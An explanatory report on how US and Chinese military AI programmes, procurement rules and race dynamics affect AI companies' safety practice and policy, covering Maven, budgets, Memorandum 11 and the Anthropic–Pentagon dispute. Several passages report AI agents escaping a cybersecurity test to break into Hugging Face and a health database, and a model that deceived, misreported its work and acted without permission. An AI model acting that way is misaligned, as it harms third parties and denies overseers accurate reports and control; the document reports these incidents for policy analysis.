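# How US and Chinese security AI programmes affect company safety practice and global AI rules

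## Security AI in the United States and China and how it reaches private companies

Security AI is artificial intelligence that governments build or buy for military, intelligence and other national security work. The United States and China matter most because they also lead the civilian technology that this work draws on. Most of their strongest models come from private companies that also serve businesses, programmers and the general public. This raises the questions of whether having a military customer changes how a company makes its models safe for everyone else, and whether the rules the two governments write for their own forces, or the exemptions they write into civilian law, later appear in other countries' laws and in treaties.

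The main American buyer of security AI is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its Chinese counterpart is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Above all, both want frontier models from companies. These are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

### The American programme

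Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, helps soldiers choose targets. The software company Palantir supplies it. The system combines separate military systems and intelligence sources in one interface and, according to DefenseScoop (2026), shortens the process of finding and striking a target. Image-recognition software outlines possible targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another tool proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026. By September, a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 personnel, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

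Officials credit Maven with helping US forces identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign. They also say it processes about six million pages of text a day. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* cites Defense News for both figures. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correctly identified.

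The largest share of the new money goes to autonomous vehicles. The table lists the main lines in the Pentagon's fiscal year 2027 request, from the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

| Line in the request | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, and software that lets machines operate together |
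| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $20.6 billion | Attack drones, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters, a refuelling drone |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46 billion | Mostly government-owned computing, from large regional centres to containers in the field |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI Pace-Setting Projects (additional money) | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |
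| Cyber | Over $20 billion | All cyber work, with no separate figure for AI |

The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion.

Congress has agreed to very little of this spending. Drone Dominance and the three AI lines are all in a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. The House has adopted a framework with $60 billion for defence, and the Senate had not voted on one before the November midterm elections, Mesa reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026). Democrats take control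 of Congress in January. The ordinary spending bills include far less for these programmes. The House committee's version gives the autonomous warfare group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee's version has $6.2 billion for all drone and counter-drone work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

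Even the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, depends on the stalled package for its start-up money (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, 2026). The table therefore shows what the Pentagon wants. It still indicates the department's direction, because the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that if Congress refuses, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*).

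GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform for commercial models, drew over 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Many of the tasks there are presumably routine administrative work, as in any large bureaucracy.

### The Chinese programme and military-civil fusion

China publishes far less than the United States. Its announced defence budget has no line for AI, so there is no official figure to compare with the American ones. Its general direction is public, however. PLA doctrine has for years treated "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up both decisions and machines, as the stage that follows networked warfare. Like the Pentagon, the PLA is working on decision support for commanders, drones that operate in groups, cyber operations and the sorting of intelligence. It displayed uncrewed combat aircraft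 and large undersea drones at the Beijing parade of September 2025, though a parade is weak evidence that the equipment works.

The civilian side of China's AI effort is better documented. *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research organisation RAND, found that Chinese leaders want AI to serve both economic growth and military capability, and that private technology firms drive most of the progress. The state provides capital, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, as well as subsidised computing, laboratories and training. Counting this support as military spending would overstate what the PLA spends.

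China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian technology, firms and universities serve military needs, and to bring military research into civilian industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the middle of the 2010s. It covers opening defence supply to private firms, joint laboratories, shared technical standards, and research at universities with long-standing defence ties. Links to the military vary. A company may bid for PLA work, a professor may have a military grant, or an officer may simply buy a firm's product. American officials often blur these differences by describing the policy as an order that no Chinese company can escape. Chinese law does give the state broad powers to demand cooperation, but whether the state has used them requires separate evidence.

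### Why both armies depend on companies, and how they buy

Unlike many earlier military technologies, AI mostly did not begin with government money and a military purpose. Companies fund it for civilian markets, as Bowne (2023) stressed in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, so the Pentagon is one customer among many. Even its $46 billion infrastructure request is mainly for computers, and the models to run on them come largely from outside the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) described its method as a "commercial-first approach" and awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

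In China, too, most developers of general-purpose models are companies. RAND's map of the industry lists the large technology firms, a single public institute, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot.

Commercial generative models are hard to divide into civilian and military kinds. A model that can find faults in a bank's software can also find them in an adversary's, and one that can summarise a thousand pages of contracts can do the same for intercepted messages. By 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was supplying such models through Maven. A company that trains a model for office work may therefore also have trained part of a targeting system, without having a separate weapons division and perhaps without changing the product.

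The two countries' institutions differ more than their technology. American companies can refuse military work. Google was the first technology partner on Maven and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, but Palantir took over the work and the programme continued. Anthropic faced more serious consequences in 2026 when it would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which means that a supplier's products could endanger government systems and can bar a firm from defence work. Anthropic sued. Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?* reports that a federal district judge ruled in August that the administration had illegally retaliated.

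In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, leaving out Anthropic because of the dispute, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Pentagon's own announcement lists Oracle as an eighth company and gives avoiding dependence on any one vendor as an aim. With more suppliers, the Pentagon would be less disrupted if another company refused.

No Chinese company has a comparable public record of refusing the PLA and taking it to court. The PLA buys through procurement notices, some of them public, and through state-owned arms firms, universities and military-civil fusion channels, so a private developer may be several steps removed from the final user. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, an army unit can run it without a contract, possibly without the developer's knowledge.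 A Chinese firm's silence about military work is therefore hard to interpret. The firm may consent to the work, be unaware of it, or object but have no safe way to say so publicly.

### The parts of company safety practice

"Safety" at an AI company covers five separate things, and a military customer can affect one while leaving the others alone.

The usage policy states in writing what customers may not do with the model. Because it is only text, a company can grant one customer an exception in an afternoon, without changing the model or telling anyone else.

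During development, a company gives its model safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests and behave in certain ways. This training changes the model's parameters, so every customer who receives that model gets the same safety training. Giving soldiers a model with different safety training normally means making a second version. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, told defence contractors that they might need to split their product lines in this way.

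While people use a model, separate programs called filters block dangerous requests or answers, and the company monitors activity across accounts for signs of misuse. The company can adjust both the filters and the monitoring for each customer, and on a classified network it may not be able to see the traffic at all.

In pre-release testing, staff and sometimes outside evaluators check whether a model will, for instance, help someone build a weapon or deceive the people supervising it. Companies then need written thresholds for deciding which test results should stop a release, or allow one only with added protections.

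These differences determine who is affected by a change. If a company relaxes its usage policy for the Pentagon alone, a student using the public version will notice nothing. If it weakens the training of its one main model, or releases that model before testing is complete, the change affects all its users. For an open-weight model, filters on the developer's servers don't cover copies run elsewhere, the usage policy is hard to enforce, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. Safety then depends almost entirely on testing and the decision to publish.

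### Four routes of influence

Security AI programmes affect private companies most directly through contract terms. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits. On its face, the clause changes the terms for one customer, but it could also affect how the company trains the model, depending on what happens when the model refuses a lawful order.

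A security programme can also set testing and security requirements, which could raise or lower standards. The defence policy bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would create a Pentagon programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation, according to MeriTalk. The provision is not yet law, but if it were enacted, a vendor that repaired a fault for the Pentagon would have little reason to leave it in the civilian product.

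Controls on trade and research can affect companies that have no military customers. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can obtain, and RAND found that the shortage forces them to ration computing between training models and running them. Safety tests also need computing, so a company short of chips might cut tests, or it might train fewer models and test each one properly.

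The argument that a country which stops to write rules will lose to one that does not can have some of the same effects as legal text. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that Hegseth, announcing the new command, said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". In October he directed officials to find regulations that slow the adoption of technology and that the Pentagon could revise without Congress. Here the argument affects the Pentagon's own rules. Its influence on civilian rules is harder to establish, because companies that dislike regulation have their own reasons to repeat it.

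### What would count as evidence

A good case that a security programme influenced firms or countries combines a dated change, a stated reason for it, and a comparison with firms or countries that had no exposure to the programme.

Google left Maven in 2018 and agreed in 2026 to supply AI for classified networks. This does not show that the Pentagon changed Google's safety practice. To show that, one would need to know which of the five parts of that practice changed, when they changed, and what reason the company or its officials gave at the time. It would also help to look at AI developers with no defence business. If they loosened the same policies in the same years, then competition for civilian customers or a general shift in politics explains the change about as well as Pentagon influence does.

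Government pressure alone does not show that a company changed its safety practice. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic very hard, but the company's refusal and lawsuit did not in themselves change its safeguards. The pressure might have influenced competitors that watched the dispute and quietly accepted the clause, but the dates would have to support that explanation too.

The same test applies to laws and treaties but needs different evidence. The dated change is a later text that shares wording or structure with an American or Chinese one, which would make the earlier text a regulatory template. Drafting records and ministers' speeches can show the reason for the change. The comparison is with governments that had no alliance, arms purchase or trade deal at stake. A national security exemption (a provision that leaves military or security uses outside the law) is weak evidence of copying on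 its own, because many states would exempt their armies from a civilian AI law anyway. An unusual definition that reappears almost word for word is much stronger evidence.

Evidence will be scarcer for China than for the United States. American contracts can be traced through lawsuits, budget documents and press statements, while Chinese contracts leave little beyond some procurement notices. A missing record in China should therefore lower confidence in any answer, including the answer that nothing changed.

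## The case that the security race weakens AI safety

Critics of the security race argue that when two rivals each fear the other's lead, both will give up some safety to go faster, even if neither wants to. Companies competing for customers face the same temptation, but a government can normally deal with it by holding them all to the same rules. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason not to impose those rules. On this view, the rivalry between the United States and China does the most harm by keeping governments from regulating commercial competition in this way, which can happen even if no company has a defence contract.

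### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some upper limit, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score, which represents its speed, is its capability minus its safety level, so added caution slows it by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

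The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

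Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by picking a level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the follower an expected payoff of only 0.3 (a 60% chance of success times a payoff of 0.5). So the follower races, and the leader has to choose a lower safety level to stay ahead.

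The leader can stop lowering its safety level at 0.4. To win, the follower would have to drop below 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the follower, so it gives up, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster. Without a rival, the leader would have chosen complete safety.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity stays the same and the lead grows to 0.5, safety reaches 1 and the risk falls to zero. People who want the United States to stay well ahead can therefore cite the same formula as people who want the race to stop.

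The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

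Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. By this reasoning, an intelligence agency that accurately measured a rival's progress could make the race more dangerous.

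The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that safety work always slows development and that the race ends with one winner. Neither is obviously true of AI. The model also treats companies and countries alike. Security rivalry probably matters most by increasing enmity, since a government that loses to a military adversary may fear for its survival, whereas a company that loses to a competitor loses revenue. This is a judgement about motives that the model cannot confirm.

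### The bet behind deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, found the same logic in politics in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than reducing AI's risks through regulation now. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that America would beat China through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. That year, OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Avoiding state rules would also have saved both companies money, and Abiri thinks the technology industry deliberately plays up the fear of China to avoid oversight.

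He describes the policy as a bet that a country can win first and regulate later. He rejects all three assumptions the bet depends on: that the lead will last, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first makes the country safer overall.

His figures on whether a lead lasts are now out of date. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private AI investment. The test scores probably exaggerated how far China had caught up, because a test cannot distinguish between two models that both answer most questions correctly.

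There is less evidence for 2026. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked China second to the United States in AI and called it the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. If American strength comes mainly from chips and capital, weaker safety rules did not create it and may add little to it.

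Abiri's claim that leads vanish within months was reasonable when he made it, but it is much less secure now that AI helps to build AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Amodei named this development as one of two main causes of his growing caution. If each model speeds up work on the next, a short lead could widen instead of closing.

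He also disputes that regulation slows developers much. He calls the belief that it does the "Low Drag Assumption", although the belief is that drag is high. Most of his evidence comes from other industries. Financial firms that tested products under the British regulator's supervision reached the market 40% faster than usual. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a well-organised regulator is quicker than a badly organised one, but not that a regulated company keeps up with an unregulated one, which is what a country worried about its rival wants to know.

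AI companies' experience is more useful here. Anthropic (2026) reported that its strictest safeguards so far, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, had placed a reasonable burden on its operations. It expected later safeguards to be much harder, and cited RAND's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. In China, a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. The burden of regulation therefore depends on the rule, since a filter may have little effect on a developer's work, while a delay of several months could decide a close race.

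Whether arriving first makes a country safer is the hardest of the three to test. Abiri expects lightly regulated AI to bring cheap disinformation first, then help for people who want to make biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Two incidents in 2026 gave some support to the last prediction. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Another OpenAI model got into the database of Australia's health system, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

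In the two incidents, a leading American developer's own systems harmed a Western platform and an American ally, and no enemy took part. The incidents do not show that deregulation was to blame, since that would require evidence that a missing or repealed rule would have prevented the break-ins. The evidence on biology is weaker still. Anthropic said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a lengthy laboratory trial left the real danger unclear.

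The military benefits of AI may be large if officials are right about Maven. But a country can use AI to choose targets and still regulate what companies release to the public, so those benefits do not by themselves justify taking these risks. The US government has also not always put speed first. In June 2026 the Trump administration raised security concerns about two of Anthropic's frontier models and made the company suspend them outside the United States for a time, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAIやAnthropicトップが異例の「AI減速」支持*, a Japanese news report.

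Abiri has less evidence on China, and he admits that he has to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts of rules. His best example is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. The draft would have required a licence before any release and demanded that all output be accurate. The final version dropped both demands but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict control of political content. Beijing softened the rules to help its AI industry, but a wish for economic growth explains this as well as fear of the United States does. The ERNIE Bot delay also shows that Chinese regulators were willing to slow down a leading company during the race.

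### A different meaning of "safety"

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have changed what "safety" means in a way that makes unsafe military systems easier to approve. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

Engineers who build nuclear plants, aircraft or weapons start with a limit on acceptable harm. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the everyday risks people already accept. He thought engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to allow. Later standards turned such limits into failure rates. A protective function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest of four common levels,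 and up to once in ten at the loosest.

The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays within its limit for a specific use and setting. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies use the term without following the method. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target derived from a limit society has already accepted. Other proposals offer evidence that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability.

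Khlaaf and Myers West have a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, because no test could show that vehicles in general are safe. Likewise, general tests show little about whether a language model is fit to choose targets. Yet Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI, tested general capabilities, as the companies do. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. Khlaaf and Myers West blame the race for much of this, since developers argue that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, and loose tests make quick adoption possible.

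Their criticism fits the public figures on Maven, which include no error rate. The causal claim is harder to accept in full, because companies needed ways to test chatbots for ordinary customers and would probably have developed red-teaming and capability tests without any military rival in mind. If so, the influence ran mainly from the companies to the Pentagon, which borrowed civilian methods less demanding than its own.

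Khlaaf and Myers West are also too quick to dismiss alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. They regard these tests as subjective and tied to hypothetical scenarios. But a model that ignores the limits of its task is a hazard in the ordinary engineering sense, and in September 2026 alignment tests led OpenAI to hold back a finished model for roughly that reason. However, OpenAI published no acceptable failure rate with its decision, so outsiders could not tell how bad a result would have to be to stop the next release.

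### What two companies did

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 at first appears to fit the race model. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company now separates the precautions it will take whatever others do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and has promised a risk report every three to six months. Of the five parts of safety practice, only the written threshold for stopping changed, and Anthropic did not announce the removal of any existing filter.

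Anthropic gave three reasons for narrowing its safety pledge: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, politics had turned against regulation, and no company could provide the strictest protections alone. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes a further argument, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

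These statements point to commercial rivalry. The announcement mentions neither China nor the Pentagon, with which Anthropic was in dispute that year. Competition from other American companies is enough to explain why pausing alone looked commercially damaging. Security rivalry could still have contributed by changing government priorities. Anthropic complained that governments now put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. If fear of China contributed to this shift, it also helped block the regulation that would have made a pause commercially viable. But many politicians would have favoured growth anyway, so fear of China is at most a background cause.

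OpenAI's decision seven months later fits the race model less well. On 28 September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra completed complex tasks better than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. It could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

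Jain's stated reasons concerned Astra's behaviour and did not include China. Commercial rivalry gave OpenAI reasons both for and against the delay. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward moment to have no new flagship. But customers who hand their work to an agent need a truthful account of what it did, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. The market may therefore have rewarded caution in this case, which the race model assumes cannot happen. It might not do so for a danger that customers never notice, such as a model that would help someone else build a weapon. OpenAI also gave up less than the headlines suggested, because it delayed the product but kept refining the underlying model.

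The best evidence for the critics comes from earlier that month. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Antitrust law may prevent the companies from agreeing on a pace among themselves, as The Business Times pointed out, so a general slowdown would probably need the government's help.

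Trump turned down the rival companies' request for common rules. He said very negative forces were raising things about AI that would not happen, and that he wanted America to keep its lead over China, ASCII.jp reported. Critics describe this mechanism, in which competition with a foreign rival becomes a reason to refuse common rules. He might still have refused on other grounds, since his administration had opposed AI regulation from the start. The companies also had not shown that they would accept a binding limit once it began to cost them money.

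### If one country slows down alone

A more careful argument for Trump's answer is that if the United States slowed down and China did not, China might build the most capable systems first and have more say over how everyone uses them. Anthropic argues in its paper on 2028 that democracies must lead because the leaders in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Even while calling for a slowdown, Amodei warned that simply not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

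The race model partly supports this reply, because a leader with a large advantage can put more effort into safety than one with a rival close behind. A country that gives its advantage away may only make the race tighter. But the advantage helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, and a government that treats every month of lead as a reason to go faster does not. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if developers use it to improve alignment.

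The reply is also an argument against slowing down alone, which few of the critics ask for. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries first agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then seek as much cooperation as possible with authoritarian states. The democracies would still lose some of their lead under such a plan if China refused to join. How much they could safely lose depends on how far ahead they are, and the measurements of that gap are doubtful.

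A government may not need the best models to influence AI rules. Anthropic named California, New York and the European Union as examples of governments that had begun to require safety frameworks from frontier developers. The EU is not ahead in frontier AI, but it has hundreds of millions of consumers, and companies that want to sell to them have to follow its law. Military rules may work differently, because an army does not need access to European customers.

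## The case for supplying security AI, and the dispute over who sets the limits

The military argument for democracies staying ahead in AI is that rivals will give their soldiers and spies the best AI they can get, so a democracy that holds back leaves its own forces worse equipped. Joe Biden's administration accepted this argument in the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as Memorandum 25, and warned that the United States would lose ground to competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump replaced it with Memorandum 11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave much the same reason, and accused competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

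Most leading American developers act as if they accept the case for supplying security AI. Eight companies agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, although money was presumably also a reason. Anthropic was also willing to sell to the Pentagon, but would not drop its contract's bans on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The two sides agreed that American forces should have frontier models, but disagreed about whether the seller keeps any say in how the forces use them.

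The shared premise does not answer that question or establish how much testing is enough. A targeting tool that mistakes buses for trucks is still unreliable, even if China has one too. Hegseth has put speed first, saying in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

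### What Memorandum 11 requires

Memorandum 11 sets out four "pillars" for the defence and intelligence agencies, including adoption, adaptation and accountability. Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and getting the most advanced frontier models to staff without delay. Adaptation means starting with commercial or open-source products from many suppliers and building in-house only where those do not suit the work. Accountability means that agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

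Assurance, the remaining pillar, matters most for company safety practice, because every AI system the agencies adopt must have four properties. For example, a tool that picks out military vehicles in drone video is reliable if it does this without failure under given conditions, such as clear daylight. It is robust if it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use, such as heavy snow. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it.

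Engineers at any AI company would recognise these aims. But none of the definitions contains a number, so an agency could call the tool reliable whether it missed one vehicle in ten or one in ten thousand. The definition of steerability also does not specify whose objectives count. Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, takes them to be the commander's. On that reading, a model is less steerable if its developer has trained it to refuse certain orders, even if it behaves exactly as the developer intended.

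The same pillar requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it, without the government's approval. The requirement covers what a company could do as well as what it does, so a vendor that kept a remote off switch would not meet it, even if the vendor promised never to use the switch.

A company could still train a model to refuse some requests before delivering it, and the Pentagon could test for those refusals and decline to buy. Once the system was in service, the company would need permission to suspend an account for misuse or tighten a filter, and even to repair a dangerous fault if the repair changed the system materially. There is a good military reason for this, since soldiers should not discover during an operation that a tool behaves differently from the day before. But the memorandum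 sets no time limit for approvals, and a slow one would leave soldiers using a model that its maker knows to be faulty.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy. They can do so for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, but the agency's head must report the exception to two of the president's assistants.

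Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the memorandum targets AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, but the memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon wants in its own contracts. A company that keeps no switch and only writes a limit into its contract has not clearly violated any of the four pillars, though an official could argue that the limit is an unnecessary barrier to adoption. The contract terms will have to settle the question, and Crowell & Moring expects agencies to base those terms on the pillars.

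### What the earlier memorandum required

Biden's officials put their detailed rules in a companion document, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Its strictest checks applied to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. One example is labelling someone a suspected terrorist.

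Before using such a system, an agency had to write down its purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to check that the data fitted the purpose, then test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people who had not built it evaluate it too. The agency could not use the system unless the tests confirmed that it worked and that the risks were under control. Operators needed training in how that particular system fails, and monitoring had to continue after deployment.

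| | Memorandum 25 and its Framework | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine, including inferring a person's religion from biometric data alone and removing humans from critical steps in a president's nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Detailed steps for high-impact uses | Testing of all systems, by methods that agencies had yet to write |
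| One-year exceptions | From the safety checks, renewable | From the order to end contracts |
| Reports on exceptions | To the White House, with yearly totals for the public | To the White House |

The Framework also had gaps. It left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a check that would seriously obstruct critical operations. Agencies had 180 days to start following the checks, and that period ended three months into Trump's second term, so the system may never have worked as its designers planned.

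Observers disagree about how much the change matters. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift towards speed and notes that no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty backs the new limits on surveillance and censorship. The privacy group EPIC calls the references to constitutional rights lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents made human commanders responsible for how they use AI. He seems right about the principles, but the critics are right that most of the procedure has gone.

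Some risk-management requirements may return, because Memorandum 11 orders a new policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, set out in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), already require agencies to manage the risks of high-impact AI.

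### Who answers for the use of force

The government also appeals to democratic accountability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes a soldier's orders as coming ultimately from the public, through the president they elected. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funding or summon a general. The managers of an AI company are not elected, so if they could decide which lawful operations a model will support, they would hold a power over the use of force without having to answer to the public.

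This argument is persuasive against a company that can switch off a system already in use. Commanders plan around the tools they have, so a firm that withdrew one during a campaign would in effect be making a military decision. The argument is less persuasive against a limit that the buyer knows about before signing. A company that sets such a limit is not making a military decision, because the Pentagon can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere, as it did in May.

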